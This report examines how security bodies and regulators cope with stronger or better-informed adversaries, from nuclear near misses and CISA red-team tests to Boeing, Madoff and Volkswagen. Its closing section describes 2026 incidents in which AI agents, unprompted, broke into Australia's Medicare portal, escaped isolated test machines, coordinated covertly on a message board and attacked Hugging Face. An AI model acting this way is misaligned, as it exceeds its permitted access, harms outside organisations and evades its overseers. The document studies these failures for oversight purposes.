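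Even a long record of containing weaker threats doesn't show that an institution can contain a stronger one. Vietnam scored only 49.1 on the 2019 index, and several critics of the index cited the country as proof that low scorers could do well. It kept new cases mostly in single digits a day until April 2021. Its health officials were presumably as competent then as they had been a year earlier, but they now faced the delta variant, which spread much more easily. Goldschmidt recounts that by September Vietnam had more than 13,000 new cases a day, even though the lockdown in Ho Chi Minh City was one of the strictest in the world.

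AISI's Zero Energy range likewise held against every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol but against none by the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Good management or good luck?

Researchers who study accidents disagree about how to explain a long clean record. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some technologies are both complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow thought that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help,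 because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which all seemed to run dangerous technology with remarkably few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a willingness to let junior staff act on their own judgement. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can call off a landing.

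The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. On the surface the record was perfect, with no accidental nuclear explosion or war. By 1993 it was 48 years long, which puts an upper bound of about 6% on the yearly chance of such an accident. The armed forces also had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so high-reliability theory should have fitted this case well. Evidence for Perrow's theory would therefore be stronger here than in a badly run organisation.

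Both theories were compatible with a clean record, so Sagan looked for where their predictions differed. If the optimists were right, backups should have caught failures and the military should have learned from its mistakes. If Perrow was right, backups should sometimes have caused trouble of their own. Sagan also expected officers to sometimes hide mistakes or blame them on individuals. He then looked for near misses in declassified documents and in interviews with people who had been involved.

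He found a lot of them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

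Perrow's point about backups also applies to an American bomber that was meant to prevent a false alarm but could have caused one. The United States kept a B-52 flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan points out that if the plane had hit the base, commanders in America could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

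Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. La Porte objected that Sagan had misrepresented his group, which had never claimed that good organisation could eliminate accidents, only that some organisations do much better than one would expect. The near misses are also ambiguous evidence, because something stopped every one of them. The chance of escaping ten near misses would be 60% if each had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, and 99% if each had a 0.1% chance. Sagan's cases rule out the idea that the record was clean because everything worked smoothly, but they don't show how lucky the United States was.

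Perrow's theory is hard to test for a different reason. He gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, and a prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" can't be proved wrong by any particular date. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating risk. An inspector who has read Perrow and Sagan would ask an institution about its near misses as well as its failures, and wouldn't be reassured if it reported none.

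Both theories are mainly about accidents, where several things have to go wrong together by chance. An adversary can instead look for weaknesses that combine well and exploit them together. A near miss is also more dangerous with an adversary, because an AI agent that almost gets through may record what worked and try again.

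## How have security bodies performed against skilled human adversaries?

Few security bodies publish the results of covert tests, since a failure embarrasses them and the details could help an intruder. One of the fullest public accounts comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks and can test them without warning.

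### Five months inside a federal agency

In 2023 a CISA team tested a large civilian agency, which it didn't name, by acting for five months like hackers working for a foreign state. A few contacts at the agency knew about the test, but its network defenders didn't. The team then revealed itself and spent three months helping the defenders improve.

CISA (2024) reported that the defenders did not detect the team during the five months. By the end, the team controlled the agency's main network, including some of its most sensitive systems, and had entered the network of another federal organisation. It might have stayed undetected for longer if it had not ended the test by telling the agency's security centre. The team also made detection easier than a real intruder would, by leaving the system logs intact and, after reaching its first objectives, imitating less skilled hackers to see whether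 anyone would react.

Some parts of the agency did pick up signs of the team:

- Security software caught several of the team's tools, but staff didn't review its alerts every day.
- System administrators spent weeks looking into odd activity, but the security centre never heard about it.
- The defenders left one kind of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was watching it.

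The agency as a whole therefore noticed less than some of its own administrators did.

The agency's defenders had also practised, and were used to catching its internal testers, who relied on particular methods. CISA's methods were unfamiliar and got past nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. Institutions that always practise against the same opponent may mostly learn how to beat that opponent.

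Early in the test, the team also told its contacts at the agency that a server lacked a security update. The agency took more than two weeks to install it and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. A thorough investigation should have exposed the team. The defenders' response times improved measurably once the two sides were working together, which suggests the agency had not been making full use of its staff's abilities.

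### What audits find across a whole government

Audits cover many more agencies than covert tests do, but they don't involve attacking the agencies' systems. Every year an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or an outside auditor rates each US federal agency's information security on a five-level scale, where level four normally counts as effective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that at most eight of 23 large civilian agencies earned an effective rating in any year from 2017 to 2022.

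It is hard to tell how well these ratings reflect actual security. Comparing them with the results of covert tests would help, but CISA did not name the agency it tested, so outsiders can't look up its rating.

In Britain, outsiders can at least compare departments' views of their own security with reviewers' findings. The government used to rely on departments' own assessments, from which it estimated that 25% of its organisations met minimum standards in 2022. In 2023 it introduced GovAssure, under which departments assess their critical computer systems and independent reviewers check most of the results. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the first year, when 35 organisations assessed 72 systems and reviewers checked 58 of them.

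Departments had largely overestimated their resilience. The National Audit Office says this was particularly true of those with the weakest security, so self-assessment was least reliable where accuracy mattered most. The weak points included knowing what equipment a department had, monitoring it and planning a response to an attack. Departments with these weaknesses will struggle to notice an intruder and respond in time.

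GovAssure also left out the government's outdated "legacy" systems, because many of its recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. Departments were using at least 228 of these systems in March 2024, and about half had no fully funded plan to fix their problems. One in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Some departments didn't understand which central body was responsible for managing an incident, much as the American defenders had misunderstood who was watching their traffic.

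All this came after more than a decade in which the British government had treated cyber attack as a top threat and paid for two national programmes, worth £650 million and £1.9 billion. The money funded the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), among other things. But the departments covered by the audit, which run most public services, still lacked the capacity to protect their systems, despite the importance of the task. The audit excludes systems that hold secret material, which may well be better protected.

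Later findings have been no better. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reported that the count of legacy systems had reached 319 by January 2025, though it may have risen only because more organisations had looked. In its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the UK government called the risk to the public sector "critically high" and conceded that it would miss its target of making all its organisations resilient to known attack methods by 2030. In April 2026 Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the new Government Cyber Unit, told Parliament's National Resilience Committee that two years of GovAssure results had shown widespread weakness in the same basic controls.

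### The customer who noticed

Even a wealthy technology company can fail to keep skilled hackers out. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft ran for its customers, including those of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reconstructed the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

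The first known access was on 15 May. The State Department noticed something odd on 15 June and the next day told Microsoft, which had noticed nothing. The intrusion therefore went undetected for at least a month. It may have started earlier, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

The State Department's security centre had written its own rule for spotting unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this time too the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated anyway. They deserve a good deal of credit, since Microsoft went on to find 21 other affected organisations and 503 affected personal accounts.

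The breach continued after the first alert. The hackers were using a stolen digital key that made them look like legitimate users, and Microsoft did not cancel it until 24 June, nine days after the alert. By the end they had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Warning the victims took weeks more, and some of them ignored the messages or mistook them for spam.

Microsoft never found out how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including one in which the hackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation. It soon realised that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Without knowing how the key was taken, Microsoft could not have ruled out another theft by the same method.

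The Board judged that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so the attackers' skill does not fully explain the failure.

### Airport screening

Airport screeners have a simpler task than network defenders, because they only have to find forbidden objects on people who walk up to them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) has sent undercover testers through checkpoints several times. John Roth, then inspector general, told the Senate that tests in 2011 had found significant vulnerabilities, as did a later round in 2015. In another round, DHS OIG (2017) found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations.

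The Department of Homeland Security keeps the failure rates from its undercover tests of airport screeners classified, and the well-known figures come from the press. Good Morning America repeats an ABC News report that screeners failed 95% of the tests in 2015. For 2017, International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an ABC source who put the rate at around 80%. The lower rate may not mean that screening improved, because nobody outside the department knows whether the two rounds were equally difficult.

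The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also tests its own security covertly. In 2015 it found faults in this testing and began changing it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) concluded that the testing had improved, but that the TSA still needed to fix the vulnerabilities the tests revealed. HSToday reports that in a separate round of tests on checked baggage, the inspector general again found fault with screeners, equipment and procedures.

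Yet no one has hijacked an American passenger flight since September 2001. Screening seems to have helped in the past, too. There were more than 130 attempts to hijack American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, and the number dropped sharply in 1973, when the United States began to screen every passenger. (Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed in the same year to prosecute them or send them back, so screening can't take all the credit.)

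An airport checkpoint that misses most weapons can still be useful if it deters most attackers, who have only one chance and face prison if caught. Since 2001, locked cockpit doors and wary passengers have added further protection. Deterrence would work less well on adversaries that can try again and don't mind getting caught, which may include some AI agents.

### How typical are these failures?

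Like other famous failures, these cases are not a fair sample. Someone leaked the 95% failure rate to a journalist, and a rate of 5% would have been much less newsworthy. CISA presumably published its test because it thought other agencies could learn from it.

But the official record also leaves out undetected failures. If CISA's team had been real spies, the agency they tested would have recorded five months without a serious breach. The State Department's email would have looked secure for longer if its analysts hadn't bought the extra log.

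Incident counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. The NCSC managed 777 incidents in the year to August 2021 and 430 in the year to August 2024, but a few months later it warned of a widening gap between the threats and the country's defences. The fall could mean that there were fewer attacks, that victims noticed fewer of them, or that the centre changed which cases it took on.

We can't say which bias is larger overall. Covert tests at least avoid the second one, because the testers know how many times they got in. They would be much more informative if governments published every result, including the good ones. Governments can also withdraw support from investigations. In January 2025 the new US administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were looking into Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies.

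### Defences that have held

The guard forces at American nuclear power plants are probably the best example of a security body that regularly faces a realistic opponent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must stage a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. Attackers with laser weapons try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while the guards try to stop them. If the guards fail, inspectors stay until the plant has put temporary protection in place.

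The NRC also tells plants what size and kind of attack they have to defeat. The details are secret, but the guards have a defined task and opponent, which most institutions lack. The government is responsible for defending plants against anything larger.

In the 1990s, an earlier version of the NRC's mock attacks on American nuclear plants found serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Since the mid-2000s, the NRC's public summaries have reported failures in only a small minority of exercises. Some of that improvement is probably real, since plants hired more guards and rebuilt their defences after 2001. Critics have questioned how realistic the exercises are, because plants know the dates weeks in advance. In 2004 the industry also hired the mock attackers from Wackenhut, a company that guarded about half the plants. Guards at American reactors have never faced a serious armed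 assault, so most of the evidence about their performance comes from these exercises.

Encryption has a stronger record against real opponents. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to design a new cipher. They submitted 15 designs and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard a year later. It now protects bank transfers, phones and government secrets, so anyone who broke it would gain enormously. After a quarter of a century, the best published general attack on the full cipher is only a few times faster than trying every key, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

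Cryptography has a better security record than the people who protect its keys. The hackers who breached Microsoft already had a key, so they did not need a quantum computer to break the cryptography.

### Could an ordinary agency do the same?

Both of these defences protect something small. A plant's guards can concentrate on a few groups of vital equipment inside a fence, and a cipher is short enough for an expert to study every line. Both also face frequent attacks from people trying hard to win. Plant owners pay for a large guard force that, in most years, never meets a real attacker, and NIST was able to spend years choosing a cipher.

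Strict checks are easier to maintain around a small perimeter, where fewer people pass through. Suppose guards wrongly stop 1% of the people they check. An airport system with two million passengers a day would wrongly stop 20,000 of them, while a plant that admits 500 workers a day to its inner area would wrongly stop five. The plant could investigate all five, but the airports would come under heavy pressure to relax their standards, as would a security centre with thousands of alerts a day.

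Most agencies can't make their networks as small as a power plant's, because they have to deal with the public and with one another. They could still put stronger defences around a few critical systems, but many haven't. CISA's team found no noticeable extra protection on the sensitive servers it reached, and the British government hasn't tried to find out how many critical systems it has.

Testing every agency frequently would be difficult. A single team like CISA's that spent eight months on each test would need about 15 years to test 23 large agencies once. Shorter tests would be cheaper, but a two-week test can't show whether an intruder would stay hidden for five months.

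Lack of money is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of good methods. Regulators can fine or close a nuclear plant that neglects security, but nobody can close a tax office for defending its network badly. The National Audit Office found that some British departments had significantly cut back their cyber security programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities. Each cut may have seemed reasonable at the time, because the other priorities were visible and a breach might never happen.

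Some of what worked was fairly cheap, however. The State Department detected the hackers with a better log, one well-designed rule and analysts willing to chase a possible false alarm. Few British departments accept the NCSC's offer to help them rehearse their response to an attack.

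## How have regulators performed when the regulated knew more than they did?

Regulators usually know which companies they oversee and can require them to answer questions, but the companies know far more about their own products. The history of regulation therefore shows how institutions cope with one kind of capability gap, a gap in knowledge.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more and may want something different. (The term long predates AI agents, and here the agent is usually a company.) When a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need replacing, she probably can't tell whether it's true. She could learn about brakes, pay a second mechanic to check, or count on the first one's fear of getting caught.

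Regulators can order a company to hand over information, but that doesn't always help. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to assess whether a system is transparent.

### When does the threat of punishment work?

Suppose a company could gain G by hiding a fault, the chance that someone detects it is p, and the penalty is F. In the simplest model, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1968, the threat deters the company if

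p × F > G

If the gain is 10 million and the penalty is 100 million, the chance of detection has to be at least 10%. If it is only 1%, the penalty has to reach 1 billion.

Raising penalties costs governments less than hiring inspectors, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth 300 million has a 1% chance of being caught, its expected loss from any fine is at most 3 million, so no fine will deter it from a violation that earns it 10 million.

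The condition assumes an agent that can be punished and cares about it, and it's unclear whether an AI system meets either requirement. The condition can fail for companies too. Managers act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the real one. A manager may also collect a bonus this year and leave before anyone finds out. And a penalty won't make a company address a danger it doesn't believe in.

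### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new American aircraft meets safety standards before airlines can fly it. The FAA can't check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the industry's employees do part of the checking on its behalf.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the plane to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

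The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set MCAS off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

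Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, and no rule required it to. Even the plane's chief engineer said he didn't learn of the test until 2020.

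Boeing also had a reason to play MCAS down. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that emphasising it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight testing did know, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane didn't. Similarly, at the agency that CISA tested, administrators saw odd activity that the security centre never heard about.

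The FAA could have learned about the more powerful version from its own staff, and about the simulator test by asking for the results. It also had a general warning from unions representing its engineers and inspectors, which wrote in February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the plane, that a company with so much money at stake would not always judge its own work correctly.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This seems more worrying than a violation would have been, because better enforcement wouldn't have helped.

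The FAA also responded poorly to the first crash. In December 2018 its staff estimated that without a software fix the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, but the FAA let it keep flying. This was less reckless than the estimate suggests, because Boeing expected a fix by July 2019 and only a few hundred of the planned 4,800 planes were in service. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over all those planes and years, the chance of one before July would be only a few per cent.

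But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. Two crews had already met the fault. One crashed, and the other landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them which switches to use. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the fault came to light only because one of them crashed, but they should still have cast doubt on the assumption. If half of all crews would fail, the same method predicts roughly one more crash before the fix, which is what happened.

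The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021).

Bigger fines probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training. Its managers seem to have believed that pilots would cope. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, believed it too, and told the committee that he had seen no serious warning signs in what the agency learned after the first crash.

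### Bernard Madoff

Boeing's simulator results were held inside the company, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, could have exposed Bernard Madoff by writing to someone other than Madoff. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, while claiming to make steady profits for his investors by trading shares and options.

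H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options.

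The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but it never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades existed. It came close several times:

- In 1992 staff wanted records from the central depository that tracks who owns which shares, but they got them from Madoff and not from the depository.
- In an examination that began in 2004 or 2005, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
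- In a parallel examination, an official asked the firm that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades for its records. The firm replied that his account had no activity in that period. The official didn't follow this up, and the examiners said he never showed them the reply.
- In the last investigation, the industry body told staff that Madoff had held no options on a day they had asked about. They took no further steps.

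The two parallel examinations took place in different offices, and neither knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

Many private firms saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest with Madoff. Their task was easier in one way, because they could turn him down on suspicion alone, while the SEC needed evidence that would stand up in court. They also had their own money at stake, unlike the SEC's examiners. But only the SEC could force people to hand over evidence. Corruption doesn't explain why the SEC missed the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any tie to Madoff or his family influenced the staff's work.

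The SEC's examinations of Madoff's business probably did more harm than having no examinations at all. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured some of them. An inadequate check by a trusted institution can make people more willing to trust someone the institution should have stopped.

The SEC never found Madoff's fraud. He confessed in December 2008, more than 16 years after the first complaint, when the financial crisis led investors to ask for more money than he had. A judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison, but it's hard to see how the threat of any sentence could have persuaded him to stop once he had started, because stopping would have exposed him as surely as getting caught.

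### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators used to test a car's exhaust by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this pattern, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. During a test the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. (Some AI models also recognise tests, which causes a similar problem for their overseers.)

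The tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud were meant to show that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three of them on the road. In 2013 the researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them long distances. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a Californian government laboratory.

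The researchers published their results in May 2014. Californian and federal regulators spent over a year questioning Volkswagen, which offered technical excuses and a recall that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators warned that they might not approve its 2016 diesel models. By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years.

Regulators could have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating much earlier. American officials had known such cheating was possible since 1998, when they caught makers of truck engines using a similar trick. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Yet a European Parliament inquiry found that no authority in the EU had searched for cheating software before the scandal broke. Officials had settled for innocent explanations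 of the gap, such as hills and heavy traffic.

American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each car, or about $18 billion for the 480,000 or so cars Volkswagen had sold with the most common engine. In theory, even a 1% chance of detection should have deterred a company that stood to gain less than $180 million by cheating. But the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act before the scandal was $100 million, and managers who judged by past fines and inspections had little reason to fear either. Volkswagen eventually paid more than €30 billion.

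### Banks that measured their own risks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors in many countries let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. As with Boeing, the reasoning was that the companies understood their own business best. But a model that showed less risk let a bank do more business with the same capital. Supervisors could compare a model's predictions with past losses, but many of those losses came from calm years.

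In June 2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and raised its dividend in July. In September its customers queued in the street to take their money out. The bank failed because it couldn't get enough short-term funding, a risk the approved models didn't cover.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had several banks run the same imaginary portfolio through their models. The highest resulting capital requirement was more than twice the lowest. The committee has since agreed on a limit to how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement.

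### Regimes that work despite the gap

The regulator did not find the fault itself in any of these cases. But airline passengers and patients also depend on regulators who know less than the companies they oversee, and they are mostly safe. U.S. airlines made more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that only one passenger died in an accident in those years. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation gives a worldwide rate of 12.2 deaths per billion passengers for 2017, or about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers. Regulators can't take all the credit, since airlines lose customers after crashes and pilots' own lives are at risk.

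Both regimes make the company prove that its product is safe before selling it, so a regulator who doesn't understand the product can keep refusing approval. The regulator's ignorance then hurts the company. If the regulator had to prove harm instead, the company would gain by withholding information.

In 1960, soon after joining the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a reviewer, Frances Kelsey held up a company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, because she thought the evidence of its safety was poor. She didn't know that it harmed unborn children, and apparently the company didn't either. She kept asking for more evidence until doctors abroad discovered the birth defects. Thalidomide damaged about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Such caution also makes patients wait longer for good drugs.

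A duty to prove safety can also draw out information that a company would prefer to hide. If a company withholds test results that the regulator knows exist, the regulator can assume the worst, so companies with good results have a reason to share them. The regulator can't make that inference when it doesn't know the results exist, as with Boeing's simulator test. Since 2007, American law has required drug companies to register most of their trials publicly, which makes missing results easier to notice.

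Companies also learn from trials. Only about one in ten drugs that they start testing on people reaches the market, so even the people who know most about a new drug are usually wrong about it.

Regulators can't find every problem before they approve a product, however. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is only a 26% chance that a trial with 3,000 patients will include at least one case. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases. Drug companies therefore have to report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and airlines have to report many kinds of incident.

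A crash in 1974 showed the value of sharing such reports in aviation. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing 92 people. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. With 10 million flights a year, a problem that occurs once in a million flights will occur about ten times a year, usually without killing anyone.

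The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. It neither approves aircraft nor writes the rules, so it can blame the FAA without having to admit fault. Both the FAA and the FDA can withdraw their approval. A threat to withhold approval made Volkswagen tell the truth after a year of questions had failed.

Regulators may not use these powers in time. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the older drug protected the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, when Merck withdrew it after another trial. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

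The FAA had the same powers when it approved the MAX. Boeing was supposed to show that the plane was safe and the FAA was supposed to confirm it, but for most tasks Boeing's employees did both. The House committee argues that the excellent safety record had also made Boeing and the FAA complacent. A rule that works well for familiar designs may fail when a manufacturer adds something new, as Boeing did with MCAS. In 2020 Congress passed a law to tighten certification. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists 2 of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft.

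Regulators made aviation and drugs safe by learning from a long series of failures, each with a limited death toll. That is a poor way to learn about a danger whose first serious accident might be irreversible. When a danger allows second chances, regulators can learn quickly. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. When a panel blew out of a MAX over Oregon on 5 January 2024, killing nobody, the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day.

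## What happened when AI agents reached outside organisations in 2026?

In 2026 institutions had to deal with AI agents as well as people, when agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. They were trying to answer a research question or pass a test, and they treated other people's security as an obstacle.

### The Medicare statistics portal

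Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had a website where researchers could look up statistics on medical spending. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the website. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who knew what and when. The last row of the table comes from the prime minister's announcement.

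| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has logged the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
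| 15 September | They confirm that it is | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 in the morning. It was still 18 June in the United States, so some reports give that date. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or left itself a way to get back in.

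OpenAI found the breach 54 days later, while searching the records of billions of past training and test runs, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. He accepted that this was a mistake and that it is better to warn people with partial information, Information Age reports. During the delay, the portal's owners couldn't fix a flaw they didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it too.

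The Australian side was also slow. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff were supposed to check that inbox every day but didn't see the email until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and then a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the warning hadn't gone there. Senior offices heard nine days after the email. But these delays mattered much less than OpenAI's. If Services Australia had read the email at once and told the prime minister the same day, he would still have learned of the breach 83 days late instead of 92.

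Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". That makes it worse that nobody in Australia noticed, because an ordinary agency has the best chance of catching unsophisticated breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised the government's investigation would look into why its systems had missed the breach.

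### Breaking into Hugging Face

Of the organisations that OpenAI's agents reached, Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, did best against them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the models on machines that weren't supposed to reach the internet, but the agents reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face.

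*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. It was written by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

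OpenAI had several chances to prevent it, according to OpenAI's own technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to later alerts didn't know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
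- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that they had also taken control of it. Staff shut it down, closed the hole they had found and let testing resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day by another route.

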